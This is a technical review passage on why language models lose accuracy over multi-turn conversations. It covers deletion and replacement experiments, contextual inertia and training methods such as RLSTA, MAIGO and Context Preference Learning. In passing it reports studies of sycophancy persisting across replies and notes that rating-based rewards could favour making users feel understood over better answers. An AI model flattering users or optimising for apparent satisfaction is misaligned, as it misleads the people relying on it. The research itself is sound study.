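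These results make the CollabLLM study's findings harder to interpret, because higher satisfaction and shorter sessions counted as improvements in that study. People may have saved some of that time by checking less. A reward based on users' ratings could therefore favour questions that make people feel understood, whether or not the answers improve.

### When the user corrects an earlier statement

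Waiting helps only when the model can tell that something is missing. In the MT-Refine setting, the first message looks complete but contains a mistake, such as 5 trays instead of 6. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who have since retested CollabLLM and RLAAR, argue that abstention and clarification don't suit this setting, because the user needs a first answer before there is anything to correct.

Few users would put up for long with a model that asked them to confirm every figure before answering, since most figures are right.

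The objection applies most clearly to RLAAR and ICPO. In their training, everything the user writes is true, and the model only has to decide whether it has enough information, never to replace a fact it has already used. The objection applies less clearly to CollabLLM, whose simulated user sometimes gives wrong information and may correct it later. CollabLLM's reward can favour any reply that leads to a better result, including a revised answer. But such corrections arise only by chance in its training, and the three tests don't measure them separately.

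## How a model's earlier replies cause later errors

When Mia's user mentions the 12 free rolls and the model still answers $96, its earlier answer may have caused the error, or the model may have made a new mistake that happens to give the same figure. We can't tell which from the transcript alone. A better test is to change or delete the model's earlier replies, keep the user's messages the same and see whether the final answer changes. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that a model's own replies cause later errors. Comparisons of successive replies and measurements inside the model help explain how this happens, but most show only correlations.

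### Deleting the earlier replies

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MAIGO*, call this harm self-contamination. They took sharded conversations recorded with an open Qwen2.5 model that they had not yet trained further. They had the model write its last reply twice, once with the whole history and once with only the user's messages. Programs checked both answers.

| Task | Number of problems | Accuracy with earlier replies | Accuracy without them | Gain |
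|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 382 | 16.75 | 54.45 | 37.70 |
| Mathematics | 1,319 | 60.20 | 78.01 | 17.82 |
| Database queries | 715 | 38.18 | 43.22 | 5.03 |
| Python functions | 164 | 74.39 | 79.88 | 5.49 |

The gains on the first three tasks are too large to be due to chance. The gain on Python functions is nine problems, and Zheng and colleagues treat it only as consistent with the other gains. Tool calls probably improve most because the model starts writing calls before it has all the details, and the wrong or incomplete calls then stay in the history.

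Earlier replies don't seem to account for the whole multi-turn gap. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in the study, scores 82.2 on tool calls and 61.2 on database queries when it receives the full prompt. Both scores are well above those it achieved with its earlier replies deleted, although the scoring procedures differed slightly.

Deleting the model's replies also shortens the history and puts the user's messages one after another, much like the list in a concatenated prompt. Either change might help the model by itself, so other researchers have run versions of the test that keep the conversation's structure.

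### Replacing the replies with neutral text

Li, Li and colleagues took 2,973 sharded conversations, covering six tasks and five models, and replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final reply again.

The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, because large losses partly offset large gains. Scores for tool calls rose by 0.223, with improvements in all five models, whereas scores for code fell by 0.133. Four of the models did better on average, but DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by 0.149. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (51%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (15%).

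Earlier replies may help with code because the model can edit an incomplete draft when the user adds a requirement, instead of starting again. The placeholder itself could also lower code scores, because a model that appears to have answered "Acknowledged" four times may be inclined to do so a fifth time. That might explain why code scores fell here but not when Zheng and colleagues deleted the replies outright, though the two studies also used different models.

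Li and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gains. One was that replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged" helped by shortening the history. To test this, they repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the long replacements raised the average score by 0.068 and the short ones by 0.069. This makes length an unlikely explanation, although the control matched word counts rather than token counts, and a page of repeated "Acknowledged" is unusual input for a model.

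A failed conversation may turn out better on a second attempt even if nothing has changed, so the researchers had Qwen3-14B write its final reply again in 40 conversations, both with the original history and with a neutral one. The replies scored 0.358 higher with the neutral history. These conversations had gone badly the first time, so the effect in an average conversation would be much smaller.

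### When the user refers back to a reply

Sharded conversations understate how useful a model's earlier replies are in ordinary use, because the user never needs the model to remember them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested both sharded and real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. On 103 sharded mathematics problems, replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder recovered part of the lost accuracy, in line with the other two studies. They then took 350 real conversations with chatbots and had four models answer the user's messages with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

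Hiding the earlier replies lowered quality modestly overall. The effect depended on what the user was asking for, which the researchers also had GPT-5 classify:

- **New requests** made up 36.4% of the messages after the first. Hiding the earlier replies made little difference to them.
- **Follow-ups with specific feedback**, such as asking for Python instead of Java, made up 30.5%.
- **Follow-ups without specific feedback** made up 33.1%. One user who had asked for references wrote only that the second one wasn't working.

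Huang and colleagues examined two models in detail, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2. Both did better on both kinds of follow-up when they could see their earlier replies. The reply written without them still won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and about 30% for GPT-5.2. Many follow-ups contain enough detail for the model to answer afresh from the user's messages alone.

In the main test, the earlier replies came from the chatbot in the original conversation. When the history instead contained each model's own replies, hiding them improved the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better replies with the full history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary was often the best compromise, giving replies of similar or better quality for three of the four models.

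### Which replies do the damage

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite its later replies to the recorded user messages. They did this for 237 conversations that had scored worse than the full prompt, and in 63.7% of them at least one replacement improved the final score. On average, replacing a reply improved the score 31.5% of the time, left it unchanged 57.6% of the time and lowered it 10.8% of the time.

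The figure of 63.7% probably exaggerates how often a single reply causes a poor score. The researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, so each conversation had about six chances to score better than it did the first time, and all had started with a poor score. Compared with unedited reruns, again on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing one reply still raised the score by 0.085 on average. This is smaller than the 0.148 gain that Li and colleagues found for the full set when they compared the new scores with the recorded ones. Individual results also varied between runs. Of 60 replacements with large effects, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

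The effect of replacing an earlier reply was almost unrelated to its distance from the user's final message, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by deleting only the most recent reply, for example. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the earlier replies would help, but it performed weakly, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1.

### Contextual inertia

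Editing the history shows that earlier replies affect later ones, but not how. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning, which they call contextual inertia. In one of their examples, a user asks what John's physical therapy costs and reveals that he had two two-hour sessions a week for six weeks, at $125 an hour. The correct answer is $3,000, but the model had supposed in an earlier reply that insurance might cover 80% of the cost. It kept that assumption and answered $600.

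Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured inertia by having GPT-4o rate how closely the reasoning in a model's final reply resembled that in the reply before it, from 1 (an entirely new approach) to 5 (nearly identical). They then compared conversations that ended in right and wrong answers. The resemblance was strong in most conversations, and the ratings were distributed similarly in both groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results as a second judge. The researchers conclude that models stick to bad reasoning as readily as to good.

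The measurement supports a weaker conclusion, because high similarity is not in itself a fault. A rating of 4 covers replies that keep the same steps and change only the numbers, which is often what the user needs. For example, if Mia's user corrects the number of trays from 5 to 6, the right response repeats the earlier calculation with one new figure.

The two groups also differ in whether the final answer was right, not in the quality of the earlier replies. A conversation in which the model guessed $96 and later corrected itself would count as having a good history. To test whether models treat good and bad reasoning alike, the researchers would need to sort the conversations by whether the earlier replies contained a mistake.

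To find the source of errors, they also collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer and used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each failure as an earlier wrong reply, an earlier reply that looked correct but created a misleading context, or a new mistake in the final reply. GPT-4o attributed 70% to 90% of failures to earlier replies, and the share was also above 70% for the more advanced models GPT-5-mini and o3.

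Chen, Zhang and colleagues included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information in one message. This sensibly excludes problems that are too hard for the model, but it also removes many cases in which the final reply would have gone wrong anyway. The resulting percentage therefore doesn't apply to multi-turn failures in general.

The larger problem is that GPT-4o judged causes from a transcript. Almost every early reply in a sharded conversation rests on incomplete information, so when the final answer is wrong, it is usually possible to attribute the error to an earlier reply. The researchers classified only failed conversations. If GPT-4o had found as many flawed early replies in successful ones, the flaws would explain much less. The researchers also don't report using a second judge for this classification.

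The editing experiments suggest a lower share. In Li and colleagues' study, substituting neutral replies turned 51% of failures into successes, though some of those would have succeeded on any second attempt. In Zheng and colleagues' study, deleting earlier replies reduced failures by 45% on both tool calls and mathematics, by 21% on code and by 8% on database queries. Neither study excluded problems that the model couldn't solve even when they were given in a single message, which lowers these percentages. Earlier replies are a major cause of failure on some tasks, but the "70% to 90%" figure is best read as GPT-4o's opinion about a favourable selection of cases.

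Inertia also appears outside sharded tasks. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for errors and habits carried over from earlier replies in 150 real conversations that GPT-5.2 had continued. It flagged 14.3% of 729 replies. In the most common type (39 cases), the model kept the content or style of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else. In another conversation, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model copied a setting from the UMAP code that caused an error in the new program.

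For the three most common types of error, the researchers replaced every earlier reply with unrelated text of the same length from Wikipedia or a collection of Python code. None of the 96 flagged problems came back. This makes it unlikely that long histories alone produce such errors. The result is not very surprising, though, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply it has never read. The test also doesn't show that the new replies were better. In one of them, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, calling them "unrelated garbage text". It had accepted the inserted passages as its own, which suggests that the label on a message affects how a model uses it.

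### Attention and hidden states

A model draws on earlier tokens through attention. For each token it processes, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured these weights in agents that navigate mazes, shop online and play games. They averaged the final layer's weights over its attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own set.

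As the history grew, the agent's earlier replies received a steadily larger share of attention, while the share going to messages from the environment stayed roughly constant. The attention to earlier replies also tended to line up by position. For example, the tenth token of a new reply gave unusually high weight to tokens around the tenth position in previous replies. Wan and colleagues associate this pattern with imitation. It could also arise because an agent's replies often share a fixed layout, which a model can copy without repeating its earlier decisions.

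The agents performed better with less history. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 across eight environments when it read the full history, 64.9 when it read only the last six rounds and 68.9 when the researchers cleared most of the history at regular intervals. But these cuts removed the environment's messages along with the agent's replies, so the results don't isolate the effect of the replies.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether attention identifies influential replies, using Qwen3-14B on tool calls, code and table captions. They found that replies whose replacement improved the result had received no more attention than replies whose replacement changed nothing. High attention to an earlier reply is therefore poor evidence that the reply caused an error.

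They found a slightly clearer signal in the model's hidden states, the internal vectors that each layer passes to the next. Within a conversation, a replacement changed the vectors at later user messages more when it helped than when it made no difference. The effect was small, and it reversed when the researchers pooled all the conversations without accounting for the mix of tasks. They then restored the original vector at the user's last message in the edited conversations to see whether the improvement would disappear. For table captions, the results were consistent with the improvement disappearing but too uncertain to establish it. No single internal measurement worked across all three tasks.

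In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether wrong factual answers, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist from one reply to the next. For each behaviour, they added the probability that it recurs after a reply that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that doesn't. The sum is 1 if the previous reply has no bearing on the next, and higher if the behaviour tends to persist. On one set of trivia questions, a wrong answer followed another wrong answer 44% of the time, and a right answer followed another right answer 68% of the time, which gives 1.12. The average over six datasets and three open models was 1.31, and refusals were the most persistent, at nearly 1.6.

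Simhi and colleagues also compared hidden states at the start of each reply. They averaged the vectors separately for replies that showed a behaviour and replies that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusals and between 6 and 14 degrees for wrong answers. Across models and datasets, behaviours with a larger angle tended to be more persistent (a rank correlation of 0.78). They describe this as a geometric trap, in which the hidden state would have to move a long way for the model's behaviour to change.

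The evidence for that description is only a correlation, and even the persistence may have another source. The researchers built each conversation by putting similar questions next to one another. A model that knows little about a subject will get several neighbouring questions wrong even if it answers each without seeing the others. Likewise, a model is likely to refuse several neighbouring harmful requests because they are similar. When the questions were in random order, the relationship between angle and persistence weakened. Simhi and colleagues take this to mean that history has less influence when the topic keeps changing, but the relationship would also weaken if the similarity of the questions had produced the persistence. The effect was weakest for wrong answers, the behaviour closest to Mia's $96.

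*When Attention Closes* (Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) examines how attention to the tokens that state the user's goal can drift as a conversation goes on. A model could fail in this way without sticking to any earlier answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that appearing in the prompt makes a token more probable, even if the token is random. They traced this effect to attention heads they call entrainment heads, and switching those heads off greatly reduced it. This is causal evidence, unlike most of the internal measurements above. But it comes from short prompts with distracting text, so it is still unclear whether the same heads make a model repeat $96 in a conversation.

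### Misread intent as a rival explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues give a different account in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). They argue that the model misunderstands what the user wants, and propose an intermediary that spells out the user's intent before the assistant answers. Mia's case can be read this way. The model takes the free rolls into account when it replies that they bring in no money and leaves the total at $96, but it misses that the user mentioned them to change the number sold.

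The deletion experiments suggest that misread intent isn't the whole explanation. The user's messages are the same with and without the earlier replies, so if their wording were the only problem, deleting the replies wouldn't help. Laban and colleagues' experiment with reminders also suggests this. The user restated the entire task at the end, yet models still did worse than when they received it in a single message.

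The errors that remain after the model's earlier replies are deleted are more compatible with the rival account. Deleting those replies helped little with database queries, where the model may still have struggled to combine several brief messages into one request. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' two settings, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the user added facts one at a time, and by 10% when the user corrected facts in a complete problem. A correction such as "6 trays, not 5" is hard to misunderstand, so the errors in the second setting fit inertia better. The larger drop in the first setting could include some misreading, though adding facts one at a time also gives the model more opportunity to guess before it has them all. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell much less, by under 7% in the first setting and 2% in the second, so the model mainly became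 less reliable, as in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

The two causes can also work together. Once a model has answered $96, it may read the next message as a comment on that answer instead of as part of the original question. The earlier reply would then cause the misreading. Deleting that reply would help whichever cause was responsible, so it is difficult to tell the two causes apart by editing the history alone.

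Asking a model to state what the user wants can help show why it answers wrongly. *Beyond Continuity* tests whether models can distinguish a refined request from a new one and identify the earlier messages that still matter. It reports that models often miss a change of topic and carry over irrelevant material. A similar check would work in a sharded conversation. Before answering, the model would restate the task in its own words, once with its earlier replies in the history and once without. If it correctly writes that Mia sells 36 rolls but still answers $96, it has understood the message and repeated its old answer. If it writes that she sells 48, it has misread the message, and comparing the two restatements would show whether its earlier reply was the reason.

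## Training aimed at the model's dependence on its earlier replies

If a model solves Mia's problem from a single message but repeats $96 in a conversation, its answer to the single message shows what it should have written. Four methods from 2026 build on this idea by comparing a model's output in a long exchange with its output from a cleaner input, then training it to reduce the difference. RLSTA, Found in Conversation and MAIGO deal with conversations, and Context Preference Learning with agents. None needs a stronger model as a teacher.

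### RLSTA and the anchor reward

Chen, Zhang and colleagues published reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA) in March 2026 as a remedy for contextual inertia. It uses GRPO to train only the last reply of a stored conversation. For each history h, the researchers also prepare a complete prompt c, which merges all the user's correct facts into one message. The model writes eight replies to h, and a reply y of n tokens earns

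R = V(y) + α × S(y)

S(y) = [π_ref(y₁ | c) × π_ref(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × π_ref(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]^(1/n)

V is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. S, the anchor reward, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reference model assigns to the reply's tokens when given the complete prompt instead of the conversation. The complete prompt contains none of the model's earlier replies, so a new reply that relies on an assumption from one of them will usually get a low probability.

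Suppose the reply "$72" again has three tokens, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 after reading Mia's whole problem. S is then 0.88. If "$96" differs only in that its number has probability 0.01, its S is 0.20. The researchers set α to 1 divided by the group size, here 1/8, so the two replies receive rewards of 1.11 and 0.03.

With this α, a correct reply always has a positive advantage if at least one reply in the group is wrong. When all eight are wrong, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but RLSTA still favours the replies to which the reference model assigns higher probability. The size of α does not affect the advantages in such a group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales with α.

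The anchor reward is a crude measure of correctness in long replies. In a 200-token reply with a typical token probability of 0.9, a single number with a probability of 0.01 lowers S only from 0.90 to 0.88. Differences in wording can easily have a larger effect.

RLSTA therefore depends on filtering conversations before training. The filter keeps a history only if the model answers correctly more often from the complete prompt than from that history. This removes conversations the model already handles well and problems it can't solve in either form, for which its single-message behaviour would be a poor guide.

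For each Qwen model, the researchers kept only 400 histories in which the user adds facts and 100 in which the user corrects them, all based on school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the original conversations for every model. Training Qwen2.5-3B on conversations by Llama-3.2-3B instead lowered its average accuracy from 57.2% to 55.3%, and Llama did about equally well with either source. The histories don't have to come from the model being trained, at least when they come from another small model that probably makes similar mistakes.

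RLSTA raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on sharded mathematics from 63.8% to 85.7%. The researchers also tested conversations that mix additions with corrections, which the training data did not contain. The user either gives all the facts with errors and then corrects them one by one, or corrects each error immediately after making it.

| Model | Corrections at the end: before and after RLSTA | Immediate corrections: before and after RLSTA |
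|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.6 → 66.5 | 47.1 → 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.8 → 79.4 | 54.2 → 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 → 85.8 | 61.5 → 86.3 |

The skill transfers, but in the two Qwen2.5 models it transfers much less to immediate corrections. RLSTA had little effect on mathematics problems stated in a single message, with relative changes between −0.9% and +3.3%. It also didn't make models worse at using long documents. On a task that requires repeated summaries of a growing collection, three of four models improved and the fourth barely changed.

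### RLSTA without a verifier

Many conversations have no answer that a program can check, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues also trained with the anchor reward alone. The results were close to those of full RLSTA. However, this version still depended on a verifier, because the filter used one to choose the training conversations.

A second experiment removed the filter as well. Accuracy was lower than with filtered data, but about the same as with ordinary GRPO, which had a verifier, on the same unfiltered conversations. This is the better evidence that the method could work without checkable answers, but it still comes from mathematics, where the complete prompt largely determines what a good reply looks like. If a user asked for a story, two good replies could be worded very differently, and the anchor reward would favour whichever was closer to the model's usual style.

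### Planted mistakes

A simpler way to obtain flawed histories is to insert mistakes directly. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into the conversation as if the model had given them, then rewarded the model for answering correctly. This raised accuracy after such mistakes by a relative 43% on average, compared with the same reinforcement learning without inserted mistakes.

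One of the largest gains was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in a test where the conversation repeated the same wrong answer three times before Gemma-2-2B replied. The model scored 4.0% after ordinary training and 33.8% after training with planted mistakes. Each question has four options, so a model that ruled out the planted answer and guessed among the other three would score 33.3%. Gemma may have learned mainly to reject any answer already in the conversation, which would lower its accuracy when that answer was right.

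Nam and colleagues also found that the gains didn't necessarily carry over when a model made several attempts at a problem and had to correct its own errors. A model can recover from a planted error if it is able to solve the problem, but a model that made the mistake itself may lack that ability. RLSTA's filter helps here because it keeps only conversations in which the model does better when given the complete prompt.

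### Found in Conversation

*Found in Conversation* (May 2026) combines two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to hold back an answer until it has the facts. Self-distillation then trains it to match the output it gives under easier conditions.

For the deferral stage, the researchers split school mathematics problems into sharded conversations and supplied the assistant's replies. In early replies, the assistant says in varied wording that information is missing. In later ones, it may ask for a particular fact if GPT-4o-mini confirms that the fact is both missing and necessary. The last reply is a correct answer that the model itself wrote in response to the concatenated prompt. Each pass through the data uses a different correct answer where possible, so that the model doesn't memorise one.

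The fine-tuned model tends to defer too much, and the distillation stage corrects this. The current model holds a sharded conversation and writes every reply except the last. The original, untrained model then answers the concatenated prompt, and its answer takes the place of the last reply. At each token of that answer, training compares two sets of next-token probabilities: p from the original model reading the concatenated prompt, and q from the current model reading the conversation. For an answer of n tokens, the loss is

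L = (1/n) × Σⱼ JS(pⱼ, qⱼ)

JS(p, q) = ½ × KL(p ‖ m) + ½ × KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose the original model gives 72 a probability of 0.9 and 96 a probability of 0.1, while the current model gives them 0.3 and 0.7 because $96 is already in its history. The divergence at that token is 0.21, and training lowers it by moving the current model's probabilities towards 0.9 and 0.1.

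This loss gives a target for every token of the answer, whereas a final reward gives one number for the whole conversation. The loss applies only to the last reply, because only then do both inputs contain the same facts. Earlier in the conversation, the original model's input would contain facts the user had not yet mentioned, so training on its replies would teach the model to guess.

The researchers tested five models on 103 mathematics problems, with ten runs of each. The recovery rate is the share of the original gap between the concatenated prompt and the sharded conversation that training closed.

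| Model | Concatenated prompt before | Concatenated prompt after | Sharded before | Sharded after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

Llama-3.2-3B recovered fully, but its accuracy on the concatenated prompt fell by 7.6 points. The researchers suggest that such a small model has little spare capacity for the new behaviour. With 103 problems, the confidence intervals before and after training overlap, so the true loss could be smaller. The improvements in sharded conversations are well outside the margin of error for all five models.

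### Which part of Found in Conversation matters most

The researchers added the components one at a time for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Accuracy in sharded mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7 |
| Deferral stage only | 55.6 |
| Deferral, then distillation with earlier replies from a fixed collection | 60.0 |
| Deferral, then distillation with the model's own earlier replies | 71.7 |

Learning to wait accounts for 10.9 of the 27 points gained. Distillation adds only 4.4 points when the earlier replies come from a stored collection of deferrals, and another 11.7 when the model writes those replies itself.

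This seems to conflict with RLSTA, in which another model's conversations worked nearly as well as the model's own. The difference may arise because RLSTA's stored conversations contain real mistakes by small models, whereas the stored deferrals in *Found in Conversation* are clean. A model trained with clean deferrals as its history gets little practice with the guesses it still makes in its own replies. Neither study tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, a developer could use another model's conversations as long as they contained realistic mistakes.

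The improvement doesn't appear to come from GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the example deferrals. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote them instead, final accuracy was 70.1%, close to the original 71.7%. Using a larger model as an ordinary teacher was worse than no training. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 39.2% to 30.7% when it learned from Llama-3.1-8B, which also struggles in sharded conversations.

Telling models not to answer until the user had supplied every value was unreliable. It raised Phi-4's accuracy from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%. The untrained Llama already tended to wait too long, giving no answer in 22.2% of conversations even after receiving all the facts. Training reduced this share to 3.3%.

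The mathematics-trained models needed only a short extra round of supervised fine-tuning on at most 201 examples for other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on tool calls, within five points of its original concatenated-prompt scores. But the extra examples also taught the required output format. Phi-4 reached 89.0% on tool calls in sharded conversations, above the 67.3% it originally scored from the concatenated prompt, so some of these gains are unrelated to conversation.

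In a small test, the simulated user gave false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same 20 problems without false values. This result is encouraging, but the test is easier than MT-Refine because the model had learned to wait for all the facts, so it often wouldn't have worked out an answer from the false value before the user corrected it.

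### MAIGO and replies in the middle of a conversation

The anchor reward and the distillation loss both apply only to the last reply. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues argue that training should also improve the earlier replies, because those contaminate the history. Their method, MAIGO, also appeared in May 2026. The model writes a whole sharded conversation, and training compares its token probabilities with those of a second copy that reads a cleaner input. The copy's weights are a moving average of the model's own, so it follows the model slowly.

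There are three losses:

- **Middle loss:** For one randomly chosen reply before the last, the averaged copy reads the user's messages up to that point and none of the model's replies.
- **Answer loss:** For the last reply, the averaged copy reads all the user's messages and a standard restatement of the complete task, again without the model's replies.
- **Full-prompt loss:** Both copies read the full prompt, and the loss discourages rapid changes in how the model answers it.

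Training uses the middle and answer losses together in 80% of steps and the full-prompt loss in the other 20%. All three losses compare probabilities on text that the current model wrote, including the final answer. In Found in Conversation, by contrast, the original model writes the final answer.

The middle loss also has a weight,

w = d̃ / (d̃ + d)

where d is the average absolute difference between the two copies' log-probabilities for the tokens in that reply, and d̃ is the median of d over the middle replies so far. A reply with the median difference gets a weight of 0.5. If the median is 0.2, a reply with a difference of 0.8 gets only 0.2. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues consider the comparison less reliable when the two copies disagree strongly. The drawback is that strong disagreement can also mean that the earlier replies have had a large effect, which is what the method is supposed to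 correct.

They removed or changed one component at a time for Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are averages over mathematics, tool calls, database queries and Python functions.

| Version | Sharded conversation | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.8 | 79.3 |
| Complete MAIGO | 66.1 | 78.6 |
| No middle loss | 61.6 | 79.2 |
| Equal weights in the middle loss | 62.8 | 79.3 |
| Answer loss with only the complete task as reference | 65.9 | 77.6 |
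| No full-prompt loss | 63.8 | 77.8 |

Correcting middle replies clearly helps, but about two thirds of the improvement remains without it. Keeping the user's separate messages in the reference for the answer loss makes almost no difference to the sharded score. The result for equal weights is harder to interpret because the average weight during training was between 0.43 and 0.52. If the equal weights were all 1, using them would also have roughly doubled the strength of the middle loss.

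These versions were trained separately for each task. A single version trained on all four reached 68.3% in sharded conversations and 78.3% on the full prompt, though it used larger training batches.

The middle loss removes the influence of earlier replies, but it doesn't specifically teach a model to wait and can leave its tendency to guess. By the third message, the user has asked how much Mia earns and given the number of trays and the price. A copy that reads only those messages may also answer $96, because nothing in them suggests that she gives rolls away. Found in Conversation addresses this tendency directly with deferral examples.

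### Why not simply delete the replies?

When Zheng, Zhu and colleagues deleted the untrained model's earlier replies, its accuracy rose by an average of 16.5 points over the four tasks. Training with MAIGO raised the average by 13.3 points. The two tests used different scoring procedures, so the larger gain doesn't show that deletion is better, but deletion takes far less compute.

The argument for training the model, rather than removing its earlier replies, is that it can still read them when it needs them. Users often refer back to a reply, and Huang and colleagues found that models then do better with the whole history. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes how earlier replies also help models keep track of users' passing remarks. When a user casually mentions having cats or a shellfish allergy, a good assistant states the requirement this implies, such as recommending only plants that are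 safe for pets. Without the assistant's replies, the fact is still in the conversation but much less prominent, and models often overlook it in their final recommendation.

This also affects MAIGO's training, because the averaged copy never receives such reminders. If an earlier reply had usefully restated the allergy, the middle loss would push the model to behave as if that reply hadn't. MAIGO's test tasks rarely give earlier replies a chance to help in this way.

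Giving the reference more information can also backfire. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) found that self-distillation can leave an agent worse than before training if the teacher copy reads a complete successful attempt, because the teacher then favours copying that attempt over making the right decision at the current step. The proposed remedy, HINT, condenses what happened later into brief feedback on each turn. It matched or beat GRPO with an eighth as many rollouts. For dialogue, this supports hiding future messages from the copy that guides middle replies, as MAIGO does.

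### Context Preference Learning for agents

An agent often has no single complete prompt, because it learns about its surroundings only by acting. Wan, Cao and colleagues presented a method for this situation, Context Preference Learning, at ICML 2026. It bases its preference pairs on the observation that agents tend to imitate themselves more when they read a longer history.

At a given step, the model generates one action from the whole history and another from only the six most recent rounds. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the second action as the chosen one, the first as the rejected one, and the short history as the input for both.

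While Wan and colleagues collected pairs, the agent always carried out the rejected action, so its history filled with the kind of behaviour that training should correct. They started collecting only after at least 20 steps and skipped cases in which the two actions were the same. They gathered 1,000 pairs from each of eight environments, including mazes, a web shop and several games.

The method doesn't use a reward or human judgment to confirm that the chosen action is better. It relies on short histories leading to better decisions on average, as they did in these environments. An agent that needs to remember a dead end from ten rounds ago might choose worse with the short history, and training on that pair would then reinforce the worse action.

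The table gives average scores over the eight environments for different ways of handling the history during testing.

| History available | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Recent rounds and summaries | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Cleared at regular intervals | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 |

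Training helped Qwen3-8B in every case but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Shortening the history helped Qwen3-8B more than training did. The untrained model scored 64.9 with only six rounds of history, while the trained model scored 59.0 with the whole history. The training pairs came from the same environments as the tests, so the results don't show whether the training would help in other environments.

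In the best pairs, which gave the 72.5 in the table, the preferred action was based on six rounds of history and the rejected one on the full history. Preferring one round over six gave 70.3. An agent needs some history to know what it has already tried, and preferring one round over six penalises its use of that information.

After training, Qwen3-8B's attention to matching positions in its earlier replies fell by more than 10%. The drop fits Wan and colleagues' account of imitation, although attention alone is poor evidence of what causes an error. The model's scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

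### Follow-ups from September 2026

With Intent-OPSD, Chen, Chen and colleagues extended self-distillation to conversations in which the user proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it. The current model receives the whole dialogue and generates a final answer, while a frozen copy of the original model receives a complete prompt for the task the user settled on. If the user in the Mia example suggests changing 6 trays to 4, the frozen copy receives a problem with 4 trays if the user accepts the change, or 6 if the user rejects it.

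The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two copies' probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the current model's answer. As in RLSTA, the researchers first select problems, keeping only those where the original model can solve both versions from a single message. They trained four models with 7 to 26 billion parameters and tested them on tool calls, code, database queries and mathematics.

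| What happens in the conversation | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user only adds facts | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| The user also asks two clarifying questions | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| The user proposes and accepts a change | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| The user proposes and rejects a change | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

Intent-OPSD's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was largest when the user accepted a change and disappeared when the user rejected one. On mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 64.1% on accepted changes but fell from 37.9% to 23.3% on rejected ones. This may be because the model learned partly to adopt the newest figure, whether or not the user accepted it. The pattern is not consistent across models, but it shows that making a model more likely to update can also make it update when it shouldn't.

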